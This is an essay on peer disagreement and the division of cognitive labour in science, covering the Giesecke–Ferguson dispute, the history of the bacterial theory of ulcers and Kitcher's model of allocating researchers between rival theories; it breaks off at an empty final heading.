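# Standing Firm and the Value of Dissent in Research Communities

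## What standing firm means, and why a community might need it

Philosophers use the term "peer disagreement" for disputes between people who are about equally well placed to judge the matter. Such disputes are common in science. Johan Giesecke and Neil Ferguson had one in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Giesecke, an emeritus professor at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, advised Sweden's public health agency. Ferguson, a mathematical biologist, led the COVID-19 team at Imperial College London and sat on the British government's scientific advisory group. Both worked from roughly the same early data, most of it from China and Italy. They disagreed about the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, and about whether strict measures such as school closures would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run. Neither changed his position,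 though each knew the other's view.

Cocchiaro and Trpin, in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, use the case to ask whether the two men were being reasonable. They report that the most prominent position among epistemologists, who study what a person ought to believe, is that both men should have given ground, while philosophers of science often think science benefits when people like them stand firm.

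### Two ways to respond to a peer

An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as competent on the disputed question as oneself. Some philosophers have used a stricter definition, which requires the same evidence, background knowledge, intelligence and reasoning ability. Cocchiaro and Trpin reject it because hardly anyone outside a thought experiment meets it. They count two people as peers if both are in equally good positions to judge the claim, which for scientists means having similar records of success and failure in the field. Scientists who work differently can still be peers. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology and the Kyoto Primate Research Institute set up their experiments and interpret their data very differently, yet a primatologist from one could be the peer of a primatologist from the other on how great apes gesture.

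A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means thinking a claim as likely true as false. Conciliation means moving one's credence toward a peer's after learning that the peer disagrees. If Giesecke had a credence of 0.8 in some claim and Ferguson 0.2 (the numbers are invented), conciliation would move each of them well toward the other, and on the most demanding versions of the view both would end at 0.5. Steadfastness means keeping one's confidence after learning that a peer disagrees.

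The main reason to conciliate is that a peer's dissent is evidence of one's own error. The philosopher David Christensen, who defends conciliation, gave an example in *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall. Two meteorologists have the same training and the same data, and in past disputes each was right as often as the other. One becomes confident that it will rain tomorrow, the other that it will be dry. An oracle then tells them that both forecasts were perfectly rational readings of the data. Christensen thinks the one who expects rain should still become less confident, because she knows she is right in about half of such disputes. The example matters for science because the evidence there often allows more than one sensible interpretation. A scientist can be right that her interpretation is sensible and still be no more likely than her colleague to be correct.

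The main reason to stand firm is that the original evidence may still favor one's view. Suppose the data point to rain and the forecaster read them correctly. Her colleague's mistake doesn't change the data, and it seems odd that she should give up a good conclusion because of it. Steadfasters therefore let her rely on her original reasoning, at least when it was good, to judge which of them made the mistake. Conciliationists want her to judge this on independent grounds, such as track record or whether either of them has been drinking.

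Christensen defends the demand for independence with the case of a pilot in an unpressurized plane. The pilot calculates that he has enough fuel to reach a farther airport, then notices that he is flying so high that lack of oxygen may have impaired his reasoning without his feeling it. He can't settle the worry by pointing to the same calculation, even if it is correct. The argument is convincing for the pilot, who has a specific reason to suspect his own thinking. It is less obvious that disagreement alone gives a healthy scientist the same kind of reason, and Christensen admits that he has not yet found a precise general statement of the independence requirement that satisfies him.

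Someone who dissents from a whole research field faces many peers, which strengthens the case for giving way, though by less than their number suggests. Ten scientists who reached a conclusion separately are better evidence for it than ten who learned it from the same teacher. In April 2020 Ferguson told an interviewer that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that this should have weighed much against Giesecke, because many of the relevant papers were still preprints and the colleagues Ferguson had in mind were probably people he knew, who may have shared his background.

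### The community's side of the question

Advice that is right about what each scientist should think might still be bad for the community's long-run search for the truth. If every chemist conciliates with every other, the field settles on one opinion, perhaps before anyone has properly tested the alternatives. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked more generally whether inquirers who each follow sound principles could together do a poor job of finding things out.

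He had two historical cases in mind. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly give off, after nearly all his colleagues had accepted Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Alexander du Toit kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move a continent. Priestley was wrong, and du Toit was right on the main point. Kitcher thinks that chemistry lost nothing by giving phlogiston every chance, and that geology was better off with a few supporters of drift than with none. Two cases picked with hindsight can't show how often stubbornness helps, since historians have less reason to write about dissenters who wasted a career, but they make it hard to dismiss the possibility that it sometimes does.

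Kitcher credits the problem to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standards by which scientists judge a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in new findings. Scientists share these standards but can apply them differently without anyone making a mistake. Accuracy, for example, favored different theories depending on what a chemist wanted to explain. Chemists who cared most about the weights of substances in reactions had reason to prefer the oxygen theory. Others wanted to know why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and they had reason to prefer phlogiston because only phlogiston explained this.

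Kuhn thought that communities gain from this looseness. In the 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he wrote that "individual variability in the application of shared values may serve functions essential to science". D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, regards this as one of Kuhn's most profound arguments and a neglected one. The argument is that scientists who weigh the same standards differently will not all back the same theory at the same time, so the community doesn't stake everything on one theory.

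Kuhn thought that scientists could resist a new theory for unreasonably long, as he believed Priestley had, although he also thought a historian would never find the exact point at which resistance becomes unscientific. In the postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he concedes that, once a new theory has met challenge after challenge, "only blind stubbornness can at the end account for continued resistance". A community seems to want variety that lasts long enough for people to test the rival approaches and ends once they know which is better. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has called this pattern transient diversity.

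Kuhn's answer relies on scientists differing honestly about the merits of theories. Kitcher raises a harder case, in which a community wants variety even though all its members could reasonably agree that one theory is inferior, so someone has to keep working on the inferior theory. Even where scientists do differ honestly, they may not divide between theories in useful proportions. Kitcher remarks that if it was equally reasonable in the 1920s to accept or reject continental drift, geology would have done better with a more even split than it got.

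John Stuart Mill (1859) had defended dissent on related grounds long before, arguing in *On Liberty* that silencing an opinion does most harm to the people who reject it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct their error, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. He pointed out that even the Catholic Church, which he thought the most intolerant of churches, listens to a devil's advocate before it declares anyone a saint.

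Mill was writing about censorship and mainly wanted to establish that society must let dissenters speak. He added that a dissenter who has sought out and answered every objection has a right to trust her judgment over that of people who haven't. Christensen agrees that this gives her some reassurance, but thinks Mill overlooked the case in which both sides have done this. If Giesecke and Ferguson had each studied the other's arguments with care and remained unconvinced, their failures to persuade each other would count equally.

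### Belief, public position and work

Arguments for standing firm often fail to distinguish three things a dissenter can hold on to. She can keep the same credence in her view. She can keep defending a position in public, whether in papers, at conferences or in front of a minister. She can also keep spending research effort on a theory or approach, whatever her credence in it. Philosophers call this last option pursuit.

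Ferguson, for instance, could have shifted his own belief halfway to Giesecke's estimate, kept running his models, and given the government both numbers. A scientist can even argue for a theory without believing it, as the physicist William Bragg seems to have done with his account of X-rays. Philosophers call such attitudes acceptance (treating a claim as a premise in inquiry) or endorsement (committed advocacy of a theory).

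Standing firm affects different people depending on the form it takes. A private belief mostly affects the person who holds it, while pursuing an idea takes time and money. A public position can influence a government, and Cocchiaro and Trpin cite an evaluation of Swedish policy according to which stricter measures would have significantly reduced the harm to people there. They take this as a warning that a scientist who stands firm for the good of science may do harm outside it.

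Their own argument shows how easy it is to confuse holding a belief with continuing to work on it. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover should both lose confidence, they say, because neither expects any further evidence. Two teams that disagree about the mechanism of a rare disease may do better to stay steadfast, each pursuing its own line of research until someone can gather evidence that settles the question. But the medical example only requires both teams to keep working. Each could lower its credence to 0.5 when it learns of the other's view and still continue its research.

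This suggests a simple solution, in which everyone believes the better-supported theory and some work on the other one. Kitcher considers this proposal, taking the distinction between belief and pursuit from the philosopher Larry Laudan, and concludes that it doesn't remove the difficulty by itself. Presumably a scientist should believe the better-supported theory because she wants true beliefs. But it seems she should also work on that theory for the same reason, since pursuing a doctrine that is probably false is likely to lead to more falsehood. She has a reason to work on the theory she thinks is worse only when she takes her colleagues into account.

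This seems a little too strong as a general claim. A chemist alone on an island could sensibly spend a month on a theory she gives a credence of 0.3, if a month is enough to refute it and her favorite theory needs ten years of work. Kitcher's claim is more plausible when rival programs each take up a career and nobody can follow both. A scientist who then takes on the less likely program has to want the truth for the community, including its past and future members, more than she wants it for herself. Kitcher calls scientists altruistically rational if they will pursue a theory they regard as inferior when that helps the community reach its goals.

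If a field does better with a dissenter in it, the field has a reason to pay her, and she may have a reason to carry on, but neither is a reason to think her view is true. A fact makes a theory more probable only if that fact is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Mill's defense of dissent doesn't make any particular opinion more probable, because he argued that people gain from hearing an opinion whether it is true or false. Likewise, geologists in 1930 had a reason to want somebody working on continental drift, and they would have had the same reason if the continents didn't move.

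There is a small exception, because nobody gains from work on a theory with no chance at all. If a well-run field is willing to keep a dissenter on, that is faint evidence that her view isn't hopeless. It might justify raising her credence from 0.05 to 0.1, but not to 0.8. In any case, if Giesecke may keep his confidence because disagreement is good for epidemiology, so may Ferguson, and at most one of them is right about the fatality rate.

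A scientist who excuses her stubbornness by its good effects on the field needs evidence that it has them. Mill made a similar point against governments that wanted to protect useful beliefs from criticism. He observed that the usefulness of an opinion is as open to dispute as its truth.

A harder difficulty is that belief may be what keeps people working. Christensen allows that a field full of opinionated inquirers might discover more, perhaps because they would be more motivated to do research. He replies that a useful belief can still be irrational. If believing he was an exceptionally gifted philosopher made him write more papers with fewer errors, he would gain many truths, but he would have no better evidence of his gifts. Cocchiaro and Trpin are more willing to accept this kind of irrationality. They suggest that a steadfast scientist may be at fault as an individual but excusably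 so, given what her community gains, provided that she keeps engaging with her peers and treats their dissent as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. How much steadfastness a community needs depends on how many of its members can work hard on ideas they think are probably wrong. Kitcher did not claim that there are many. He described his altruistic scientist as an even more "bloodless ideal" than the one historians and sociologists had already criticized.

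## The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, abandoned and revived

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Most are caused by infection with a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and can be cured with antibiotics. The medical profession accepted this only after 1984, although researchers had been finding bacteria in stomachs for a century and some had blamed them for ulcers. Philosophers of science often cite the episode as a case where each scientist had good reasons for their choices, but the field still followed the worse theory for thirty years.

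### Bacteria and acid before 1954

In 1893 the Italian anatomist Giulio Bizzozero described spiral organisms, then called spirochetes, in the stomachs of dogs. Two Japanese researchers, Kasai and Kobayashi, reported in 1919 that they had passed such organisms from cats to mice and then to rabbits, some of which developed erosions and inflammation of the stomach lining. They also cleared the organisms from mice with Salvarsan, an arsenic drug for syphilis. Barry Marshall, one of the two Australians who eventually established the bacterial theory, writes in *A Brief History of the Discovery of Helicobacter pylori* (2016) that nobody applied the idea to human ulcers.

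Some researchers did blame bacteria for human ulcers, but the wrong ones. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, describe two cases. Early in the twentieth century, Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought reached the stomach through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the sources of infection. His work was well known, but later researchers could not replicate it, and doctors noticed that people with such infections could be healthy.

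The best human study of the period, Freedberg and Barron's *The Presence of Spirochetes In Human Gastric Mucosa* (1940), found no evidence that spirochetes caused disease. Freedberg and Barron examined stomach tissue that surgeons had removed from 35 patients with cancer or ulcers. They found spirochetes in 13 patients, usually in or near a cancer or gastric ulcer, but in only 2 of 54 slides from patients with duodenal ulcers. They warned that finding the organisms required silver stains, which make the bacteria stand out from the tissue. They also suspected that the fasting and stomach washing their patients underwent before surgery might remove the organisms. They may well have been right, since every patient with a duodenal ulcer in Marshall's study four decades later carried the bacterium.

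When Freedberg and Barron presented the work, Frank Gorham, a doctor from St. Louis, told the meeting that he had been treating stubborn ulcers with bismuth injections for about ten years, with encouraging results. He thought somebody should look further for an organism that thrives in acid. Bismuth is highly toxic to *Helicobacter*, but nobody at the meeting could have known that.

Karl Schwarz had coined the slogan for the rival acid theory, "no acid, no ulcer", in 1910. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve responsible for acid secretion. It remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Other doctors blamed stress or an "ulcer personality", an idea that gained support when ulcers became more common among soldiers in the Second World War. By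 1950 many researchers thought ulcers had several causes acting together, rather than acid or bacteria alone.

### Palmer's study and after

Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published the three-page *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human* in 1954. He had sampled the stomach lining of living people with a suction device, which removes a scrap of tissue without the doctor seeing where it comes from. He saw nothing in the samples that he could reasonably take for a spirochete, and he attributed the earlier sightings to organisms from the mouth, which he thought multiplied only after death or close to ulcers. Marshall gives the study's size as 1,140 specimens in Warren and Marshall's (1983) *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis*, the pair of letters to *The Lancet* that reopened the question. Radomski and colleagues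 give 1,180 subjects, a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints.

Palmer ought to have found hundreds of infected people. In a chapter of *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell, Marshall estimates that more than half the population carried the bacterium at the time. The usual explanation, which Marshall gave in 1983, is that Palmer used the routine stain, hematoxylin and eosin, and not a silver stain. By 2001 Marshall was less sure, and wrote that nobody knows how Palmer went so wrong and that the stain is a guess. It is a good guess but may not be the whole explanation, because the bacteria are hard but not impossible to see with the routine stain, and Palmer was looking for them. He also cited Freedberg and Barron, who had warned that the routine stain shows the bacteria poorly.

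Researchers continued to see the bacterium after 1954. Susumu Ito at Harvard published an excellent electron microscope picture of it in 1967. In 1975 Steer and Colin-Jones in Britain saw spiral bacteria in 80 percent of their gastric ulcer specimens, but when they tried to grow them they grew something else, possibly a contaminant. A few doctors treated ulcers with antibiotics. John Lykoudis in Athens gave a mixture of his own to hundreds of patients, with great success by Marshall's account. Chinese doctors used the antibiotic furazolidone from 1972, and in a Beijing trial a decade later it healed 73 percent of ulcers, against 24 percent on placebo.

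### Warren and Marshall

In June 1979, Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed a thin blue line on the surface of a stomach biopsy. He thought it was bacteria. His colleagues could not see them until he used a silver stain, and then doubted that they mattered. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005), Warren gave much of the credit to the flexible endoscope, a viewing tube that let doctors take small samples from many patients and preserve them at once. Before about 1970, pathologists had mostly seen stomachs from operations or autopsies, in which the lining decays and the bacteria vanish.

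Warren had no clinical partner until 1981, when Marshall, a gastroenterology trainee who needed a research project, came to see him. In 1982 they studied 100 patients having endoscopies. Warren graded the tissue, the microbiologists tried to grow the bacteria, and each department coded its results separately. The first 34 cultures failed, probably because technicians threw the plates away after two days, as they did with routine samples. Then a plate stayed in the incubator over the long Easter weekend, which gave the slow-growing bacterium time to appear.

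Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, found the bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 patients with active inflammation of the stomach and in 2 of 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them, as did 18 of 22 with gastric ulcers. They said that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect.

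The editors of *The Lancet* wanted the paper but, Warren recalled, could not find reviewers who believed it. Martin Skirrow, a microbiologist who had chaired the conference where Marshall presented the findings, had the work repeated in his laboratory and told the editors that the results had been reproduced. A team in Birmingham was close behind with similar work. Rollason, Stone and Rhodes (1984), in *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach*, found spiral bacteria in 42 percent of 310 biopsies and linked them to inflammation, though not to ulcers.

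Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed severe gastritis, which was evidence that it causes the inflammation. Proving that it also causes ulcers took longer because the first drug combinations often failed to clear the infection. In one large study, they cleared it in only about a quarter of patients. Several groups still confirmed that clearing the infection cured ulcers. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005 for what the Nobel Assembly called a "remarkable and unexpected discovery", as Pincock reported in *H. pylori researchers win Nobel*.

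### Did one bad result sink the theory?

The usual account is that the field dropped a good theory at once because Palmer, a respected scientist, published a large negative result in 1954 that everybody read. Fukuda and colleagues, including Marshall, wrote in 2002 that Palmer's words closed the subject "as if frozen in ice". Kevin Zollman used this account to motivate a simulation in which scientists who share results quickly can settle on the wrong theory. The account still circulates, and the medical review *Helicobacter pylori Infection* traces the loss of enthusiasm for these bacteria to Palmer's study.

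Radomski and colleagues asked whether the bacterial theory had already been abandoned before Palmer's study. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 labeled as covering the causes of peptic ulcer. They obtained 163 of the 184 papers and discarded one that was mislabeled. They then searched the remaining 162 for "bacter" and "spiroch" and read each passage containing either to see whether it discussed a cause of ulcers.

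Four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one, by Barber and Franklin in 1946, discussed the idea in any detail. The string "spiroch" never occurred. "Acid" appeared in 145 papers and averaged 14.58 occurrences per paper across the whole set, compared with 0.41 for "bacter". A wider search of PubMed found 10 papers from 1943 to 1953 that contained both "peptic ulcer" and a word beginning with "bacter", and most of those were about something else, such as infection after an ulcer had burst. The same search for 1954 to 1964 found 13. In both periods these were about 0.4 percent of the papers on peptic ulcer, so the share did not visibly drop after Palmer.

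Radomski and colleagues argue that the episode can't illustrate harm from too much communication, because ulcer researchers had already stopped pursuing the bacterial theory before 1954. A good illustration would need a community that pursued the better theory and then gave it up mainly because a misleading result had spread. Radomski and colleagues also find the usual story implausible in itself, because a result that reaches everyone also reaches the people best able to spot its flaws. They would expect a controversy, with some scientists staying on each side. They know of few other cases in which a field wrongly gave up or ignored a better theory. The best known are Mendel's genetics and continental drift, and they think neither fits.

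Their evidence is strong on the narrow point, and other evidence supports it. In 1947 the gastroscopist Schindler wrote that a bacterial cause of chronic gastritis "has not been convincingly proved in a single case" (quoted in *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*). Warren recalled that teachers had presented it as a known fact that the stomach was sterile since the early days of bacteriology, long before Palmer.

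Radomski and colleagues admit some of the limits of their counts. The counts cover only one language and one decade, so they can't date the decline or explain it. Software labeled 80 of the 186 search results without a human check. The search could also miss people who studied stomach bacteria for other reasons, because indexers might not have filed their papers under the causes of ulcers. Palmer's own title, for example, mentions spirochetes but not ulcers. Papers from before 1954 also can't show whether Palmer discouraged anyone afterwards, so he may have helped to keep researchers away from the theory even if he didn't cause them to abandon it.

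Marshall's chapter in *Helicobacter pylori* suggests nearly the opposite of the usual reading. He observed that doctors who studied ulcers generally did not know about the work on spirochetes, which anatomists and pathologists had done. If so, nobody who could have connected Gorham's bismuth, Ito's photograph and Lykoudis's patients knew about all three. More communication between specialties might have ended the mistake sooner.

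### Whether holdouts would have helped

In 1950 it was reasonable to think that bacteria probably didn't cause ulcers. Turck and Rosenow had been wrong, Freedberg and Barron had found few organisms in patients with duodenal ulcers, and acid treatments worked fairly well. But it was less reasonable that almost nobody was checking, because the failed replications were evidence against only two particular bacteria, and the field seems to have generalized from them to all bacteria. Šešelja and Christian Straßer had already argued in 2014 that the theory still deserved pursuit in the 1950s because its supporters could answer each main objection. For instance, they could answer Palmer's by pointing to silver stains. This is a good case for pursuing the theory, since having a few people use silver stains would have taken little effort, but it gave nobody a reason to believe it.

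A researcher who had kept pursuing the bacterial theory could have stained samples like Palmer's with silver and compared people who had the bacteria with people who didn't. This might have revealed the link to gastritis ten or twenty years earlier. Growing the organism would have been harder, because the methods for culturing bacteria that need little oxygen became well known only in the late 1970s. Antibiotic trials were possible much earlier, although weak drugs could have produced discouraging results.

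The bacterial theory also had a real holdout, Lykoudis, but he didn't shorten the delay. The medical community shunned him and fined him for treating ulcers with antibiotics, according to *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on Zollman's work. The slides also present Zollman's claim that a few dogmatic defenders of the theory might have brought the discovery forward. A lone believer apparently needs someone like Skirrow to repeat the work and vouch for it. Warren, who did revive the theory, started from a microscope slide he couldn't explain. He had not been holding out for the theory and knew nothing of the earlier sightings.

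Accounts of the prize tend to present it as a reward for stubbornness. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, repeats the praise that the two men "with tenacity and a prepared mind, challenged prevailing dogmas". The winners also supplied much of the history. The story about Palmer goes back to Marshall's 1983 letter, and Fukuda's version appeared in a book Marshall edited.

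Suppose that a science drops a hundred theories in a century, that three of them are true, and that one determined researcher stays with each of the hundred (the numbers are invented). Historians will write about the three, and their readers will think dissent nearly always succeeds, when it succeeded 3 percent of the time. The dissent could still be worthwhile if the three discoveries were large and the other 97 researchers lost little. The ulcer case is useful evidence of how large the gain can be, because antibiotics would have cured a great many people with ulcers, but it is not evidence of how often dissent succeeds, since philosophers chose the case knowing how it ended.

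Rosenow belongs in that count too. He held that bacteria caused ulcers and defended this for years with experiments other people couldn't repeat. Patients who followed his advice had surgery on their teeth and tonsils for a disease that did not originate there.

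## Two rival theories and one community: Kitcher's model of divided labor

The ulcer case suggests that a field can lose when nobody works on a less likely theory, but it doesn't show how many people should work on it. Kitcher built a small mathematical model for such questions in his 1990 paper. Much of the later work on the division of cognitive labor, meaning how a community's researchers are spread across rival theories, methods or problems, extends his model or criticizes it.

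Almost every chemist in Europe favored phlogiston in 1774, and by 1804 the theory had been abandoned. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that at noon Lavoisier performed an experiment that reversed the two figures. If chemists all follow the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they hear the news. None of them has made a mistake. But a ruler who could assign chemists to theories, whom Kitcher calls a philosopher-monarch, would think this a bad use of them, because a difference of 0.02 is hardly a reason to leave either theory with no one working on it.

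### Two methods and N scientists

Kitcher begins with methods rather than theories because the algebra is easier. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-ray crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so they all use it. But only model building would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure.

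The model has N scientists, of whom n1 use the favored method and n2 use the other. Each method has a return function, which gives its chance of success for the number of people working on it. The chance is zero with no workers, rises with each one who joins, and approaches a ceiling p as the number grows. One function with this shape is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. With k = 0.05, each newcomer closes about 5 percent of the remaining gap between the current chance and the ceiling, so early arrivals raise the chance most.

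Kitcher also assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. The community's chance of getting an answer is then the sum of the two methods' chances, and the best split is the one that makes this sum largest.

Take an illustrative case with 100 scientists, k = 0.05, and ceilings of 0.8 for X-rays and 0.2 for model building. (Kitcher wants the ceilings to add up to less than 1, so these figures sit right at his limit.)

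| Split (X-rays : models) | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0, everyone on the favorite | 79% | 0% | 79% |
| 93 : 7, where prize-seekers settle | 79% | 6% | 85% |
| 64 : 36, the best split | 77% | 17% | 93% |

The favored method loses very little when people leave it. The hundredth X-ray chemist adds about 0.03 percentage points to X-ray work's chance of success, while the first model builder adds almost a full point to model building's.

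To find the best split, keep moving people to wherever the next one adds more, and stop when the two methods are level. One more person adds roughly kp·e^(−kn) to a method that already has n. Setting the two amounts equal and canceling k gives

p1·e^(−k·n1) = p2·e^(−k·n2)

and taking natural logarithms gives

n1 − n2 = ln(p1/p2)/k

In the example, ln(4) is 1.386, and dividing by 0.05 gives a gap of about 28 people. With 100 people in all, 64 work on one theory and 36 on the other.

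In the formula, the difference in size between the two groups doesn't depend on N. The first 28 scientists should all join the favorite, and after that new recruits should divide equally. A field of 1,000 would split 514 to 486, which looks strange when one method is four times as promising as the other. But with hundreds of people on each method, both are so near their ceilings that many other splits would do almost as well.

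The minority method should get somebody whenever the field is larger than the gap, that is, when

kN > ln(p1/p2)

In the example kN is 5 and the logarithm is 1.386, so the condition holds easily. It would fail only if the favorite were more than 148 times as promising as the minority method. A short deadline works against the minority method because it gives each worker less time, which lowers k. Even when the condition holds, the gain from dissenters can be tiny. If model building had a ceiling of 0.008, the best split would put four people on it, and they would raise the community's chance of success by about 0.03 percentage points.

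Kitcher points out that the two methods may respond to effort at different speeds. This matters for theories that look unlikely but are easy to test, as the bacterial theory of ulcers was in 1950. If the minority method has a ceiling of only 0.05 but responds ten times as fast as the favorite, the best division assigns it eight researchers, which raises the community's chance of success from 79 to 84 percent. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, similarly treat the decision to pursue an idea as weighing its benefits against its costs.

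The benefit of dividing the community depends a good deal on the assumption that the methods can't both succeed. Kitcher calls this a simplification and says the conclusions are qualitatively similar without it. They are, but the benefit is smaller. If the methods in the example succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 78 to 22, and it gives an 81 percent chance of success, against 79 percent for putting everyone on the favorite. A second method adds much more when it is likely to work in the very cases where the first fails.

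### Truth-seekers and prize-seekers

Kitcher considers two ways a scientist who cares only about finding the truth might choose a method. She might ignore her colleagues and pick the method that would give her the best chance working alone. Or she might look at what everyone else is doing and join the group that would be most likely to succeed with her in it. Either way, all 100 scientists in the example end up using X-rays.

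A scientist who chose the method where she would add most to the community's chance of success would join the model builders if there were fewer than 36 of them. She could still believe that X-rays were the better bet, since the model concerns only what people work on. Kitcher would call her altruistically rational, and he refuses to remove the problem by redefining individual rationality to match.

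He then imagines a neighboring country where the chemists are "ruthless egoists". Each wants the prize for finding the structure, and if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win it. So a chemist's chance of winning the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

Mayo-Wilson's lecture slides *The Social Structure of Science* (2013) simplify this further. One program has a 0.1 chance of success and its rival 0.01, however many people work on them, and scientists choose one after another. The first few take the better program. The eleventh scientist's own chance of success would be about 0.009 if she joined ten others there and 0.01 if she worked alone on the worse program, so she chooses the worse one.

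In the worked example, when all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.79 percent chance of winning the prize. A lone model builder would have a 0.98 percent chance, so chemists switch until seven are building models. Each chemist's chance is then about 0.85 percent with X-rays and 0.84 percent with models, and nobody can gain by switching. The community succeeds 85 percent of the time, which is better than the truth-seekers' 79 percent but well below the 93 percent it could reach.

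Prize-seekers stop switching to the minority method too early because each cares about her share of a method's success, and most of that success would happen without her. With 93 people on the favorite and 7 on the minority method, one more person adds about 18 times as much to the community's chance of success on the minority method as on the favorite, yet her own chance of winning is almost the same on either.

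Kitcher gives a simpler rule, that prize-seekers settle in proportion to the methods' ceilings, or 80 to 20 here. He adds in a footnote that the rule holds only if, in effect, that number of workers would bring the minority method close to its ceiling. In the example, 20 people would bring it only 63 percent of the way, so the rule doesn't apply. If k were 0.5, prize-seekers would settle at 80 to 20, and the community would be almost certain to succeed. But if the field had only 50 members and k were still 0.05, nobody would leave X-rays, although the best split would be about 39 to 11. So prize-seekers spread out when the favored method is crowded enough, but how far they spread depends on numbers that the general argument doesn't specify.

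A community could correct the shortfall by offering a larger prize for success by the unpopular route. In the example, the split would stay at 64 to 36 if the prize for a model builder were about 2.6 times as large as the prize for an X-ray chemist. Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, study a more general model in which people choose among projects of differing importance and difficulty. They show that a community can become more productive when some questions bring more credit than they deserve, or when some researchers receive a disproportionate share of it.

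### The priority rule

Scientists compete mostly for credit, and a custom called the priority rule gives nearly all of it to whoever makes a discovery first. Someone who reaches the same result a month later, with as much skill and effort, gets little or nothing, which seems unfair. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the custom in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He sees any system of scientific rewards as a way to distribute researchers among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well when a second success adds little.

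The structure of a molecule is such a case, because once one team has published it, society gains almost nothing when another team finds it again. If runners-up were rewarded too, scientists would have more reason to take up work likely to duplicate someone else's. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the rule as pushing scientists in two directions. They want a project that is likely to succeed, which draws them to the favorite, and they want to finish first, which draws them to projects with fewer people.

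*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defense depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. The priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's work, but a second discovery has real value if the first may be wrong. The ulcer story supports the objection, because under a strict priority rule Martin Skirrow had little to gain from having Marshall and Warren's work repeated. Some journals have softened the rule. According to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, eLife and the PLoS journals offer "scoop protection", which lets researchers publish findings identical to ones already in print. They do this partly out of concern that races for priority produce careless research.

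Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the rule can fail and leave one program with far too many researchers. According to Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, one of Strevens's explanations is that nobody can measure a project's success objectively for years, so its standing depends on the opinion of other scientists. An unpopular project may lose its funding before it produces anything that would change their minds. This is a serious problem for the model of the prize, because the chemists in it don't need anyone's approval to keep working until they find the structure.

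### From methods back to theories

Kitcher returns to phlogiston near the end of his paper. Two rival theories have probabilities q1 and q2, which add up to 1, with q1 slightly larger. A community that works entirely on the more probable theory gains u1 if that theory is true and loses u1 if it is false, so its expected gain is (q1 − q2)·u1.

Suppose instead that both theories get enough workers for a proper trial. Kitcher makes the optimistic assumption that only a true theory can overcome all its known problems, and that a true theory given a proper trial will do so with probability p. The dispute then ends correctly with probability p, and the community gains u2, which is less than u1 because some of its members spent their time on the false theory. If the dispute doesn't end, the community gains nothing. Dividing the labor is better when

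p·u2 > (q1 − q2)·u1

For the chemists of April 1787, q1 − q2 is 0.02. Even if a true theory has only an even chance of overcoming its problems and u2 is half of u1, the left side is 0.25·u1 and the right side 0.02·u1, so the chemists should divide between the theories. If the theories' probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, the right side would be 0.6·u1 and they should all work on the same one. The formula therefore supports a divided community while a dispute is close, but gives little support to Priestley in the 1790s, when hardly anyone else was on his side. It also can't assign any value to one stubborn chemist, because a theory with too few workers counts as untried.

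Ambition can also help divide scientists between rival theories. Kitcher shows that if scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory, they divide in proportion to the theories' probabilities. In 1787 this would have put 51 of every 100 chemists on one side and 49 on the other.

### What the scientists need to know

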